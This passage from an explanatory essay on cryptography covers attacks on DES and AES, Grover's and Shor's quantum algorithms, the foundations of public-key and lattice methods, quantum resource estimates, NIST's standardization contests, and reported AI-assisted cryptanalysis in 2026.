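The codebreaker therefore knows the difference that enters an S-box without knowing the key, and can partly predict the difference that comes out. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) gives an example from one of the eight DES S-boxes. For a particular input difference, only 8 of the 16 possible output differences ever occur, and one of them occurs in 8 of the 32 possible pairs of inputs, so a codebreaker who guesses that one will be right a quarter of the time.

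The attack chains such probabilistic predictions together from round to round. The codebreaker gets the target to encrypt a great many pairs of messages with a chosen difference between them, then tries possible values for part of the last round key. The correct value produces the predicted difference more often than wrong ones do.

The codebreaker has to guess correctly in every round, so the chance of success falls exponentially with the number of rounds. Biham and Shamir could break an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. Against all 16 rounds, they needed about 2^47 chosen messages, which is more than a million gigabytes of text. Doubling the number of rounds only doubled the user's work, so extra rounds favor the defender in much the same way as extra key bits.

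Differential cryptanalysis breaks DES with 2^47 chosen messages, while exhaustive search has to cover 2^56 keys. Coppersmith, who had helped design DES, objected to the comparison because an attacker can test keys on their own hardware, but the chosen messages have to go through a machine that holds the secret key. He also disclosed that IBM had known about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and had designed the S-boxes to resist it. IBM kept quiet after discussions with the NSA, because publishing the design criteria would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers.

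DES's designers do not seem to have foreseen linear cryptanalysis, which Mitsuru Matsui published in 1993. It uses linear formulas that predict combinations of S-box outputs slightly better or worse than chance. With 2^43 known messages and their ciphertexts, Matsui's attack found a DES key in 50 days on 12 workstations. Even so, Landau considered exhaustive search easier in practice, since it needs only one known message. DES had enough margin to survive this apparently unforeseen attack, at least until computers became fast enough to try every key.

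AES had the benefit of all this work. Its designers, Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, arranged the mixing so that any difference passing through four rounds affects at least 25 S-boxes. A bet on one S-box succeeds at most one time in 64, so a chain of 25 bets succeeds with a probability of about

(1/64)^25 = 2^−150

There are only 2^128 different blocks, so the attacker would run out of messages long before expecting to see a single success. This defeats the basic form of differential cryptanalysis but doesn't rule out other kinds of attack.

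*Biclique Cryptanalysis of the Full AES* (Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger, 2011) presented the first published method of finding an AES key with less work than exhaustive search when the attacker has no control over the keys. It reduced the work from 2^128 to 2^126.1 for AES-128 and from 2^256 to 2^254.4 for AES-256. The attack, which is distantly related to the one on double DES, sorts the keys into groups that share parts of the calculation, does the shared parts once, and recomputes only what differs from key to key. It still has to consider every key, and the saving is a factor of three to five. At 10^18 guesses a second, finding an AES-128 key would take about 3 × 10^12 years instead of 10^13. The attacker would also have to get the target to decrypt 2^88 blocks. Bogdanov and colleagues wrote that the attack does not threaten the practical use of AES "in any way", and later refinements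 have improved it only slightly.

Attacks with much larger savings work only on shortened versions of AES. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos model found an attack on 7 of the 10 rounds of AES-128, the same number that earlier human attacks had reached. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, judged the attack no threat to the full cipher.

*Related-key Cryptanalysis of the Full AES-192 and AES-256* (Biryukov and Khovratovich, 2009) describes an attack on AES-256 that takes 2^99.5 steps, fewer than trying every AES-128 key. The attack works only if the target encrypts messages with several keys that differ in ways the attacker has chosen, which never happens in software that picks its keys at random. Still, it shows that doubling the key length does not automatically make a cipher stronger against every kind of attack.

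### Quantum search

A large quantum computer could search for keys faster than an ordinary one, using an algorithm that Lov Grover published in 1996. An ordinary search of N keys takes on the order of N steps, and Grover's takes about √N.

A quantum computer can hold all N keys at once in a combined state, in which each key has a number called an amplitude. Reading the machine yields a single key, and each key's probability of being read is the square of its amplitude. At the start every amplitude is 1/√N, so the chance of reading the right key is 1/N. Each step of the algorithm runs the cipher and flips the sign of the amplitude for the key that turns the known plaintext into the known ciphertext. It then reflects all the amplitudes about their average, which at first raises the right key's amplitude by about 2/√N. After roughly 0.8 × √N steps, that amplitude is close to 1, and reading the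 machine almost certainly gives the right key.

A quantum search reduces the number of steps needed to break AES-128 from 2^128 to about 2^64. For AES-256 the number falls from 2^256 to about 2^128, so AES-256 withstands a quantum search about as well as AES-128 withstands an ordinary one. Doubling the key length exactly cancels the square-root speedup and adds the same 40 percent of computation as before. *Resource Constraint Estimation of In-Quantum Implementated Mini-AES* (2025) notes that this speedup is provably the best possible for this kind of search. Any faster quantum attack would have to exploit a weakness in the structure of AES.

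Even AES-128 would be hard to break with Grover's algorithm. The steps have to happen one after another, and at a billion a second they would take about 460 years. Splitting the keys among 100 quantum computers would make the search only 10 times faster, whereas 100 ordinary computers would make an ordinary search 100 times faster. *Applying Grover's algorithm to AES* (Grassl, Langenberg and colleagues, 2015) presents circuits for the whole attack and estimates that breaking AES-128 would require about 3,000 error-corrected quantum bits and more than 2^86 elementary operations. Researchers have since looked for more efficient circuits, for example in *Quantum circuit for implementing AES S-box with low costs* (2025), but these reduce the resources needed for each step and leave the number of steps the same.

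### Could new mathematics close the gap?

A mathematical discovery could still break encryption that faster machines can't. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) quotes a passage in which Schneier imagines aliens with enough mathematical theory to break every encryption algorithm. He thought public-key cryptography might be vulnerable to them because it is all number theory. He could not imagine the same happening to symmetric cryptography, because it is "so much nonlinear muddle" and so easy to complicate or to give longer keys.

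AI Frontiers explains the difference. Data can be scrambled thoroughly in many ways, and it would be very surprising if one trick undid them all. Public-key methods, however, need a structure that lets strangers agree on a secret in public, and only a few known mathematical problems provide it. An insight into one of those problems could break every system that uses it.

This is a good argument that some strong symmetric cipher will always be available, but a weaker argument that any particular cipher will stay strong. AES is also tidier than the word "muddle" suggests, since its S-box comes from a short algebraic formula. In the early 2000s, some cryptographers hoped to write the whole cipher as a system of equations and solve it. No published attack of this kind breaks AES faster than exhaustive search.

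The cryptographer Matthew Green is more worried. He raised the possibility, in a series of posts in October 2026, that AI will vastly outperform people at breaking both symmetric and public-key ciphers. Schneier (2026), in *The Future of AI Cryptanalysis*, replied that he had more faith in cryptographers' habit of over-engineering their designs. By late November, rumors of an AI breakthrough were circulating, and a group of experts had formed to review any results. Schneier (2026), in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?*, inferred from the list of members that they expected results about public-key rather than symmetric methods. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that the official statement that followed did not settle the matter, since US agencies referred only to "some cryptographic systems currently in use."

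Green and Schneier disagree about how much safety margin symmetric ciphers have and how quickly AI could eliminate it. For AES-128, the public record suggests a margin of three rounds out of ten. Defenders can widen the margin by adding rounds, and doubling the rounds would only about double the running time.

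## What does the safety of public-key cryptography rest on?

A symmetric cipher protects two people only after they have agreed on a key. In 1974 Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, proposed a way for strangers to agree on one while an eavesdropper hears everything they send. He submitted it as a course project, and the instructor rejected it. *Merkle's Key Agreement Protocol is Optimal* (Barak and Mahmoody, 2008) describes it as the first such method, at least in open research.

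### Merkle's puzzles

Alice makes n puzzles, each of which takes about n steps to solve, and hides a different secret in each. She could, for example, encrypt each secret with a key that has only n possible values. Bob picks one puzzle at random, solves it, and publishes a hash of the secret so that Alice knows which one he has. They now share that secret. Eve, the eavesdropper, doesn't know which puzzle Bob picked, so on average she has to solve half of them, which takes about n²/2 steps.

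If n is a billion, Alice and Bob each do about a billion steps, which takes a computer a few seconds. An attacker who can make 10^18 guesses a second, the speed assumed earlier for AES, would find their key in half a second. To make the attack take a week, Alice would have to send about a trillion puzzles, or about 18 terabytes even at 16 bytes each.

In Garfinkel and Dafoe's notation, R = D/A is roughly n/n², or 1/n. This ratio still falls as both sides get faster computers, which is why Merkle argued that his method would become more useful over time. But it falls far more slowly than for a symmetric cipher, where each extra key bit halves it.

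Barak and Mahmoody proved that scrambling alone can't provide more than a quadratic gap. They model a perfect scrambling function as a public black box that gives a random but fixed answer to every question. If Alice and Bob each ask it at most n questions, Eve can find their key with high probability by asking on the order of n² questions. Alice and Bob's only advantage over her is the questions they both asked. Eve uses their public messages to work out which questions those probably were, and asks them herself. Given what she then knows, what Alice knows is almost independent of what Bob knows, so they can't agree on anything Eve can't predict.

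The best earlier result, by Russell Impagliazzo and Steven Rudich in 1989, showed that Eve could attack with about n^6 questions. That left room for a method that took 10^9 steps to use and 10^54 to break, which would have been good enough for many purposes. The new proof ruled out such a method. It counts only questions to the black box and lets Eve do unlimited other computation, so it doesn't rule out better methods that exploit the inner workings of a particular function. It does show that strangers need more than a good scrambler if they want a large gap between the work of using a method and the work of breaking it.

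### Diffie–Hellman and RSA

Merkle discussed his ideas with Diffie and Hellman, who published a much better method in 1976. It uses arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after division by a prime number. Suppose the public prime is 23 and the public base is 5. Alice picks a secret exponent, 7, and sends Bob the remainder of 5^7, which is 17. Bob picks 3 and sends Alice the remainder of 5^3, which is 10. Alice raises Bob's 10 to the 7th power, Bob raises Alice's 17 to the 3rd, and each takes the remainder. Both get 14, because both have found the remainder of 5^21.

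Eve has seen 23, 5, 17 and 10. The obvious way for her to get 14 is to find the exponent that turns 5 into 17, a problem called the discrete logarithm. With a prime as small as 23, she can try all 22 exponents. With a 2,048-bit prime, Alice and Bob need only a few thousand multiplications, because they can square repeatedly instead of multiplying by the base one step at a time. Eve has no comparable shortcut for finding the exponent.

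Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published RSA in 1977. (Clifford Cocks had found an equivalent method in 1973 at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, which kept it secret until 1997.) A toy key takes four steps to make:

1. Choose two secret primes, p = 61 and q = 53, and multiply them to get N = 3233.
2. Compute (p − 1)(q − 1) = 60 × 52 = 3120.
3. Choose a public exponent that shares no factor with 3120, such as e = 17. The public key is 3233 and 17.
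4. Find the private exponent d for which 17 × d leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 3120. It is 2753, since 17 × 2753 = 46,801 = 15 × 3120 + 1.

To encrypt the number 65, the sender computes 65^17 and keeps the remainder after division by 3233, which is 2790. The recipient raises 2790 to the power 2753, again keeps the remainder after division by 3233, and gets 65 back. Together, the two steps raise 65 to the power 17 × 2753, which equals 15 × 3120 + 1. The 3120th power of any number that shares no factor with 3233 leaves a remainder of 1, so raising such a number to the power 15 × 3120 + 1 and taking the remainder gives the original number.

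Anyone who knows 3120 can compute the private exponent. Knowing (p − 1)(q − 1) is equivalent to knowing the two primes, as Atkins, Graff and colleagues point out in *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage*. An attacker can easily factor 3233 by trying the primes in order, reaching 53 on the sixteenth attempt. For a 2,048-bit N, which has 617 digits, this approach would take far too long to be practical.

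Diffie–Hellman and RSA offer a far larger gap between users' effort and attackers' effort than Merkle's puzzles do. But they depend on algebra that Merkle's puzzles don't need, and Barak and Mahmoody note that unforeseen attacks could exploit it.

### Key lengths for RSA and elliptic curves

Attackers already exploit some of the algebra in RSA. The square of 57 is 3249, or 3233 + 16, so 57² and 4² leave the same remainder after division by 3233. Their difference is

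57² − 4² = (57 − 4)(57 + 4) = 53 × 61

Two squares that leave the same remainder when divided by N will factor N about half the time. When N has hundreds of digits, an attacker can't expect to find such a pair by chance, but can assemble one. The attacker collects many squares whose remainders factor into small primes, then multiplies together a selection of them. If every prime appears an even number of times across the selected remainders, the product of those remainders is also a square. Each square collected is useful on its own, so the attacker makes steady progress, as codebreakers did with the Vigenère cipher but cannot do with AES.

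The fastest known method of this kind for large numbers is the number field sieve. Its running time grows roughly as

exp(1.9 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

This is much slower than exponential growth in the length of N. Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues (2026), in *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications*, put the attack on 2,048-bit RSA at about 2^112 operations. To raise that figure, RSA users need much longer keys. These are the usual equivalents, in bits:

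| Security | Symmetric key | RSA | Elliptic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | 112 | 2,048 | 224 |
| 128 | 128 | 3,072 | 256 |
| 192 | 192 | 7,680 | 384 |
| 256 | 256 | 15,360 | 512 |

Raising RSA's security from 128 to 256 bits requires a key five times as long. With ordinary multiplication, the computation needed for decryption grows as the cube of the key's length, so it increases about 125-fold. The same increase in security requires about 40 percent more computation with AES.

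Elliptic-curve cryptography avoids most of this overhead. An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + 7, which Bitcoin uses. Adding two points means drawing a line through them, finding the third place where the line meets the curve, and reflecting that point across the horizontal axis. Cryptographers use the formulas for this addition but keep only remainders after division by a large prime. The private key is a number d, and the public key is the point Q = dG, the sum of d copies of a fixed public point G. Repeated doubling makes this fast. For example, computing 100G takes six doublings and two additions, because 100 = 64 + 32 + 4.

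An attacker has to recover d from G and Q. The best published general attack computes many combinations of the form aG + bQ until two of them give the same point, and the attacker can then solve for d. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is slow. An algorithm that can only add points and compare the results can get information about d only from such collisions, and each pair of points can reveal at most one value of d. W points form about W²/2 pairs, so covering 2^256 possible values of d requires about 2^128 points.

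This is a proved limit, which is rare in cryptography, but it applies only to algorithms that treat points as opaque labels. The number field sieve does not work that way, because it uses the fact that whole numbers break down into small primes. Nobody has published a comparable way to break down points on a well-chosen curve, and the short keys are safe only if there isn't one. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reported weaknesses without naming the affected methods, and elliptic curves are among the methods suspected.

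### Lattice problems

A lattice is a regular grid of points. In two dimensions, two arrows from one point to others are enough to describe the whole grid, and many different pairs describe the same one. Finding the grid point closest to a given spot is easy with short, nearly perpendicular arrows and harder with long arrows that point in almost the same direction. With long arrows like these in hundreds of dimensions, the fastest known algorithms take exponential time.

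The usual way to build encryption on this uses equations with small errors. Suppose Alice's secret is x = 7 and y = 20, and everyone keeps only remainders after division by 101. She publishes three equations that her secret almost satisfies:

5x + 11y ≈ 54

14x + 3y ≈ 56

30x + 8y ≈ 68

Each right-hand side is off by 1. To send Alice a single bit, Bob adds up a random selection of the equations. If he picks the top and bottom ones, he gets 35x + 19y ≈ 21. For a 0, he sends those numbers as they are. For a 1, he first adds 50, about half of 101, to the right-hand side, making it 71. Alice puts her secret into the left-hand side and gets 19. If Bob sent 21, the difference is 2, which is close to 0. If he sent 71, the difference is 52, which is close to 50.

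Anyone could find x and y with school algebra if the equations had no errors, but each step of the algebra multiplies the errors until they hide the answer. An attacker could try every combination of errors in three equations, but ML-KEM, the main lattice-based standard for agreeing on keys, has between 512 and 1,024 unknowns. In geometric terms, the exact right-hand sides for all possible secrets form a lattice, and an attacker who wants Alice's secret has to find the lattice point close to the spot she published.

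The best attacks known against lattice-based cryptography work on a block of dimensions at a time to find shorter arrows that describe the same lattice. The computation they require grows exponentially with the block size they need, and Żarski and colleagues report that quantum computers improve only a constant in the exponent. Lattice users can therefore increase security with moderately longer keys, much as users of elliptic curves can. The exponential growth also means that an attack that needs smaller blocks can do great damage. In July 2026, an AI-found attack roughly halved the block size needed against HAWK, a lattice-based signature method.

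### What a security proof gives

When cryptographers call a method provably secure, they have usually proved a reduction, which turns any way of breaking the method into a way of solving a certain mathematical problem. If nobody can solve the problem in a practical amount of time, nobody can break the method.

Breaking the public-key method that Michael Rabin published in 1979 is at least as hard as factoring, and the proof is one of the simplest of its kind. The sender encrypts x by squaring it and keeping the remainder after division by N, so anyone who wants to break the method needs to find square roots in this arithmetic. A machine that could do that could also be used to factor N. For example, to factor 3233, someone could pick a number at random, say 57, square it to get a remainder of 16 after division by 3233, and give the machine the 16. Four numbers have that square, namely 57,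 −57, 4 and −4. The machine receives only the 16, so its answer can't depend on which of them was picked. Half the time it will return 4 or −4, and then 57 − 4 and 57 + 4 are the factors of 3233.

The guarantee covers only attackers who eavesdrop. An attacker who can get the owner's computer to decrypt chosen messages can factor N by following the security proof, using that computer as the machine. Cryptographers later developed methods with proofs that cover this kind of attacker too.

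RSA doesn't have a reduction of this kind. Someone who can factor N can decrypt RSA messages, but nobody has proved that a codebreaker has to factor N to do so. Lattice methods have better theoretical support in one respect. Miklós Ajtai showed in 1996 that solving random cases of certain lattice problems is at least as hard as solving the worst cases of related ones. Oded Regev proved a similar result for equations with errors in 2005. These results give some assurance that randomly chosen keys aren't easy cases of a hard problem. But the proofs are too loose to determine key lengths, so designers base those on the best known attacks.

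All of these reductions rest on a hardness assumption. Nobody has proved that factoring, discrete logarithms or lattice problems lack a fast solution, and calling a scheme "post-quantum" doesn't mean such a proof exists. Żarski and colleagues caution that published figures for the resources an attack needs describe the best known strategies and are not guaranteed minimums.

### Impagliazzo's five worlds

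These proofs are missing because they would also settle one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, whether P and NP are the same. P is the set of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the set whose solutions it can check quickly. Factoring is in NP because anyone can check an answer by multiplying. Most researchers believe that some problems in NP are not in P, but nobody has proved it. *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds* (Andrews, 2011) explains that if P and NP were the same, a computer could quickly reverse any function that it can quickly compute. It could then quickly find a key that fits a given ciphertext, so a proof that any cipher with short keys is secure would also prove that P and NP differ.

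That proof alone would not make cryptography safe. A cipher needs problems that are hard in nearly every case and that someone can produce together with their solutions. Impagliazzo's *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995) describes and names five possibilities. A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse.

| World | What is true there | What cryptography survives |
|---|---|---|
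| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something close to it | One-time pads and a few other methods that need no hardness assumption |
| Heuristica | Some NP problems are hard, but hard cases hardly ever turn up | The same |
| Pessiland | Hard cases are easy to produce, but not along with their solutions, so one-way functions don't exist | The same |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption doesn't | Symmetric encryption, hashes and digital signatures |
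| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | Nearly everything in use today |

AI Frontiers describes a broad consensus that we live in either Minicrypt, a world where one-way functions exist but secure public-key cryptography is impossible, or Cryptomania, a world where secure public-key cryptography is possible. The case for Cryptomania is weaker because it depends on a handful of structured problems being hard to solve.

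Life in Minicrypt would be less private. Two people could still exchange keys face to face, perhaps by scanning a code on each other's phones. But to visit a website securely for the first time, they would need an intermediary that already shared a key with them and another with the site, much as a SIM card holds a key shared with the phone company. The intermediary could read everything they exchanged with the site, and a government could order it to do so. AI Frontiers suggests splitting the job among several providers in different countries, for example five, so that reconstructing a key would require any three of them to cooperate. Merkle's puzzles would still work in Minicrypt if its one-way functions were strong enough, but the gap between the effort of using them and the effort of breaking them would still be small.

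The five worlds differ in which fast algorithms exist, whether or not anyone has found them. People could live in Cryptomania even if every public-key method they use were broken. They could also live in Algorithmica without noticing, if the algorithms took n^100 steps or nobody discovered them.

AI systems solved several famous mathematical problems in 2026. In September, after an OpenAI model had solved one about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, AI Frontiers still described the questions that separate the five worlds as unsolved. The weaknesses reported in December leave those questions open, and OpenAI and Anthropic say the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Even a fast method for factoring or computing discrete logarithms on ordinary computers would not settle whether P equals NP or whether one-way functions exist, because nobody has shown that factoring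 or discrete logarithms are among the hardest problems in NP. It would, however, leave fewer reasons to believe that we live in Cryptomania.

### The RSA-129 challenge

No one has proved that the mathematical problems behind public-key cryptography are hard, so confidence in them comes from years of failed attempts to solve them. An early forecast for RSA was far off, which shows that such confidence can be badly misplaced.

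In August 1977 Martin Gardner described RSA in his *Scientific American* column and printed a challenge from its inventors, who offered $100 to the first person to decrypt a message encrypted with a 129-digit number. Rivest estimated that factoring a 125-digit number would take at least 40 quadrillion years on a hypothetical machine that could multiply two such numbers and take the remainder in a nanosecond.

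Atkins and colleagues decrypted the message in April 1994. It was "The magic words are squeamish ossifrage." About 600 volunteers on the internet had used more than 1,600 machines to collect suitable squares, called relations, for the quadratic sieve, an older relative of the number field sieve. After just under 220 days they had 8.4 million relations, and a supercomputer needed another 45 hours to find combinations in which every prime appeared an even number of times. The first three combinations failed, and the fourth gave the factors.

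Faster computers explain only part of the error in Rivest's estimate. Atkins and colleagues calculated that a factoring method invented after 1977 would probably take about two months on the hypothetical computer Rivest had assumed. His estimate was 240 quadrillion times longer. The quadratic sieve might take less than a day on the same computer.

The estimate was also unusually bad. Rivest could not remember how he made it, and Atkins and colleagues suspect that he used the fastest method with a published analysis and miscounted a zero. When he and his colleagues formally introduced RSA the following year, they already assumed a much faster algorithm. Later forecasts were more accurate. Atkins and colleagues warned that an organization with a few million dollars and a few months could break the 512-bit keys then in common use, and researchers factored a number of that size in 1999. The AI-assisted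 factoring records of 2026 are still far short of 2,048 bits.

Better factoring algorithms had made every RSA key weaker than its owner thought, but lengthening a key still added much more work for the attacker than for the user. RSA users therefore switched to longer keys, as DES users had.

### Shor's algorithm

Peter Shor's quantum algorithm, also from 1994, takes away that difference in growth. Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, illustrate it by factoring 77. Pick a number at random, such as 18, and compute the remainders of its powers after division by 77. They run 18, 16, 57 and so on, and reach 1 for the first time at the 30th power. The number 30 is called the period. Half of it is 15, and 18^15 leaves a remainder of 43, whose square must therefore leave a remainder of 1. This is another pair of squares with the same remainder:

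43² − 1² = 42 × 44

The product of 42 and 44 is a multiple of 77, and 42 shares the factor 7 with 77, while 44 shares the factor 11. Some choices fail. The powers of 15, for example, reach 1 after five steps, and the method needs an even number of steps. At least half of all choices work, so a few attempts are enough.

When N has 617 digits, the period is usually an enormous number too, and ordinary computers have no known fast way to find it. A quantum computer works with qubits, or quantum bits, which can hold a combination of 0 and 1. It finds the period as follows:

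1. It puts a set of qubits into a combined state that contains every exponent from 0 up to about N².
2. It computes the power for all these exponents at once. The results repeat with the unknown period r.
3. It applies an operation called the quantum Fourier transform, which makes the amplitudes of most values cancel out. Those that survive are close to multiples of the number of exponents divided by r.
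4. Reading the qubits gives one such value, from which an ordinary computer can usually work out r.

Grover's algorithm gets only a square-root speedup against AES because it treats the cipher as a black box. Shor's algorithm gets a far larger speedup against RSA because it exploits the regular pattern in which powers of a number repeat in modular arithmetic. Multiples of a point on an elliptic curve also repeat regularly, and a variant of the algorithm solves both modular and elliptic-curve discrete logarithms. A large enough quantum computer would therefore break RSA, Diffie–Hellman and elliptic-curve cryptography.

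Longer keys do little to protect against Shor's algorithm. The number of steps in the algorithm and the honest user's work both grow roughly as the cube of the length of N, so R no longer falls toward zero as keys get longer. In the estimates that Żarski and colleagues collected, moving from 2,048-bit to 3,072-bit RSA raises the number of error-corrected qubits an attacker needs only from 1,399 to 2,043.

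Shor's algorithm itself is not in doubt, and *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) presents versions of its attacks on 2,048-bit RSA and a standard 256-bit elliptic curve that a computer proof checker can verify. It is still unknown whether lattice problems have a hidden regularity that some other quantum algorithm could use. Pappalardo and colleagues argue that researchers should put as much effort into looking for one as they have into improving Shor's algorithm, because trust in the replacements depends on the lack of such an attack.

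### How large a quantum computer would it take?

Physical qubits are unreliable, so a machine has to spread each dependable "logical" qubit over many of them. Most estimates assume about one error per thousand operations. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking 2,048-bit RSA would take 20 million physical qubits. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million* (Gidney, 2025) cut this estimate by a factor of more than 20 without assuming better hardware, mainly through approximate arithmetic and denser storage of idle qubits.

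The estimates fell again in 2026. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Google researchers, calculated the computing resources needed to break Bitcoin's elliptic curve on hardware like Gidney's. Other studies assumed different hardware. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) assumed superconducting qubits with many more connections, and *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) assumed atoms that lasers can move around. Pappalardo and colleagues assumed "cat" qubits, whose design suppresses one of the two main types of error.

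| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | under 1 million | under a week |
| Webster and colleagues, February 2026 | RSA-2048 | under 100,000 | nearly a month |
| Babbush and colleagues, March 2026 | 256-bit curve | under 500,000 | about 20 minutes |
| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | 256-bit curve | 26,000 | about 10 days |
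| Cain and colleagues, March 2026 | RSA-2048 | 102,000 | 97 days |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | 256-bit curve | about 30,000 | 1 hour |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | RSA-2048 | about 23,000 | 3 days |

Elliptic curves are the easier target because their keys are short. In the October estimates, breaking the curve takes roughly 1/120 as many of the most resource-intensive operations as breaking RSA.

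The smallest estimates assume hardware that nobody has built, and most come from companies developing it. Babbush and colleagues point out that the design by Webster and colleagues needs each qubit to connect to ten others and uses error-correcting codes that nobody yet knows how to decode efficiently. Pappalardo and colleagues assume that one type of error occurs in a cat qubit about once a century, far less often than in any experiment so far. If it occurred once an hour, their design would need about 45,000 qubits to break RSA. Cain and colleagues report that machines based on atoms have run error-corrected computations on up to 500 qubits. Experimenters have held about 6,100 atoms in place at once, but without computing with them.

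More efficient algorithms keep reducing the hardware requirements. A public contest invites people to improve the most resource-intensive part of the attack on Bitcoin's curve, the addition of two points, and Guang and colleagues report that entrants have cut the resources it needs by 86 percent. Żarski and colleagues describe this progress as partly AI-assisted. In November 2026 Guang and colleagues also showed how to divide the attack into 102 separate runs. Each is about a quarter the size of a run in an earlier design, which needs about three runs to be almost certain of finding the key. The 102 runs take about nine times as much work in total as those three, but the machine can be less reliable because it has to avoid errors only for the length of one short run.

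Published estimates may soon stop showing how far the attack has advanced. Babbush and colleagues decided that releasing their circuits was no longer responsible, and instead published a cryptographic proof that they have them. Three months later, other researchers published a circuit itself, which needs comparable resources.

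## How are cryptographic methods tested, standardized and replaced?

Cryptographic systems "earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them," as Anthropic (2026) put it in a joint statement with OpenAI. For that to happen, someone has to persuade skilled attackers to spend time on a new design and publish what they find. Governments and companies then have to adopt the designs that survive, and abandon them if someone later finds an attack.

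### The AES and post-quantum contests

IBM and the NSA had kept the design criteria for DES secret. When NIST set out to replace the cipher in 1997, it held an open contest instead. Anyone in the world could enter a cipher, provided they published the full design and gave up royalties if it won. Anyone could also attack the entries. NIST received 21 submissions and accepted 15 as complete.

Rival teams did much of the attacking. At the first conference, in August 1998, Deutsche Telekom presented a cipher called Magenta. Audience members, including designers of two other entries, Serpent and Twofish, worked out an attack on it before the conference ended.

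A year later NIST narrowed the candidates to five. Published attacks had ruled out some of the other ten, and others were too slow. In October 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, which became AES. NIST thought Serpent had a larger security margin, but Rijndael was faster on many kinds of hardware. No one has published a practical attack on the full version of any finalist.

NIST used the same approach to find public-key methods that could resist quantum computers:

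| Date | Stage | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Submitted | 82 |
| December 2017 | Accepted as complete | 69 |
| January 2019 | Second round | 26 |
| July 2020 | Third round | 15 |
| July 2022 | Chosen as standards | 4, with 4 more kept for further study |
| August 2024 | Published as standards | 3 |

Two of the three published standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, are lattice methods. The third, SLH-DSA, makes signatures from hash functions alone. In March 2025 NIST also picked HQC, which uses error-correcting codes, as a backup for ML-KEM. HAWK competed in a later NIST contest for additional signature methods until its designers withdrew it in July 2026.

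### Rainbow and SIKE

Two of the 15 methods in the third round were broken in 2022. The first was Rainbow, a signature method from 2005 and one of NIST's seven finalists. Its public key is a set of quadratic equations in many unknowns, and a signature is a solution to them. Such equations are generally very hard to solve, but the signer builds them from a hidden set that is easy to solve. In February 2022 the cryptographer Ward Beullens found a much faster way to uncover the hidden set. At the lowest security level, which was supposed to be as hard to break as AES-128, his attack recovered a private key in an average of 53 hours on a laptop.

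On July 5, 2022, NIST kept SIKE, a method for agreeing on keys, for a fourth round of study. On July 30, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of the Belgian university KU Leuven posted an attack that broke its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. Breaking the largest version, which was supposed to be as secure as AES-256, took less than a day.

SIKE's secrets are routes between elliptic curves. Each user starts from the same public curve, takes a secret series of steps, and publishes the curve where they end up. Each also publishes what their route does to certain points, so that both can reach a common final curve. Castryck and Decru combined those points with a theorem Ernst Kani published in 1997. This let them check a guess at one step of the route, so they could recover the route one step at a time, much as Kasiski and Kerckhoffs had recovered Vigenère keywords one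 letter at a time.

Larger keys could have restored Rainbow's security, but they would have made it less attractive than the older, simpler method it came from. No key length could have made SIKE secure, because the attacker's work, like the user's, grows only as some power of the key length. SIKE therefore never had the exponential gap between the attacker's work and the user's that protects a good cipher.

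### How much is survival worth?

Supporters of the contest can point out that researchers broke both methods before anyone depended on them. Google and Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, had tried SIKE on real web connections in 2019, but they combined it with an elliptic-curve method, so an attacker would have had to break both. In its 2025 review of the post-quantum migration, Cloudflare noted that researchers had broken some more cryptography since its last review, but "nothing close to what's deployed."

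Rainbow and SIKE also suggest that long survival is weak evidence of security. Rainbow was 17 years old when it was broken, and SIKE's basic design was 11. Kani's theorem, which the attack on SIKE used, had been in print for 25 years, but few cryptographers followed that part of mathematics. Another attack left a signature method called GeMSS far below its claimed security. All three were among the 15 methods that had survived the first two rounds. Daniel J. Bernstein, a cryptographer with several entries of his own in the contest, counted in 2023 that nearly half of the original 69 had turned out to be easier to break than AES-128, at least in their smallest versions. He found the same for more than a third of those that NIST advanced to the second round.

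The number of years a method has survived is also a poor measure of how hard anyone has tried to break it. AI Frontiers estimates from the field's publications that there are only a few thousand active cryptography researchers, and perhaps a few hundred in any one branch of post-quantum work. If AI systems can do many times as much work as these researchers, methods may face more scrutiny in a year than they once did in decades. McEliece, the oldest post-quantum encryption method, had held up for nearly 50 years when researchers published an AI-assisted attack in August 2026. Preliminary estimates put the computation needed to find a key below NIST's minimum.

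The contests have been good at removing bad designs. Every symmetric cipher they selected has lasted so far, but their results have been a poor guide to which young public-key methods will last. This fits the earlier point that public-key cryptography needs structure an attacker may be able to exploit. One reason to trust lattice methods more than SIKE or Rainbow is that they had received more attention. NIST still hedged by standardizing SLH-DSA, which would remain secure even if someone broke every lattice method.

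### Export limits, the Clipper chip and Dual_EC_DRBG

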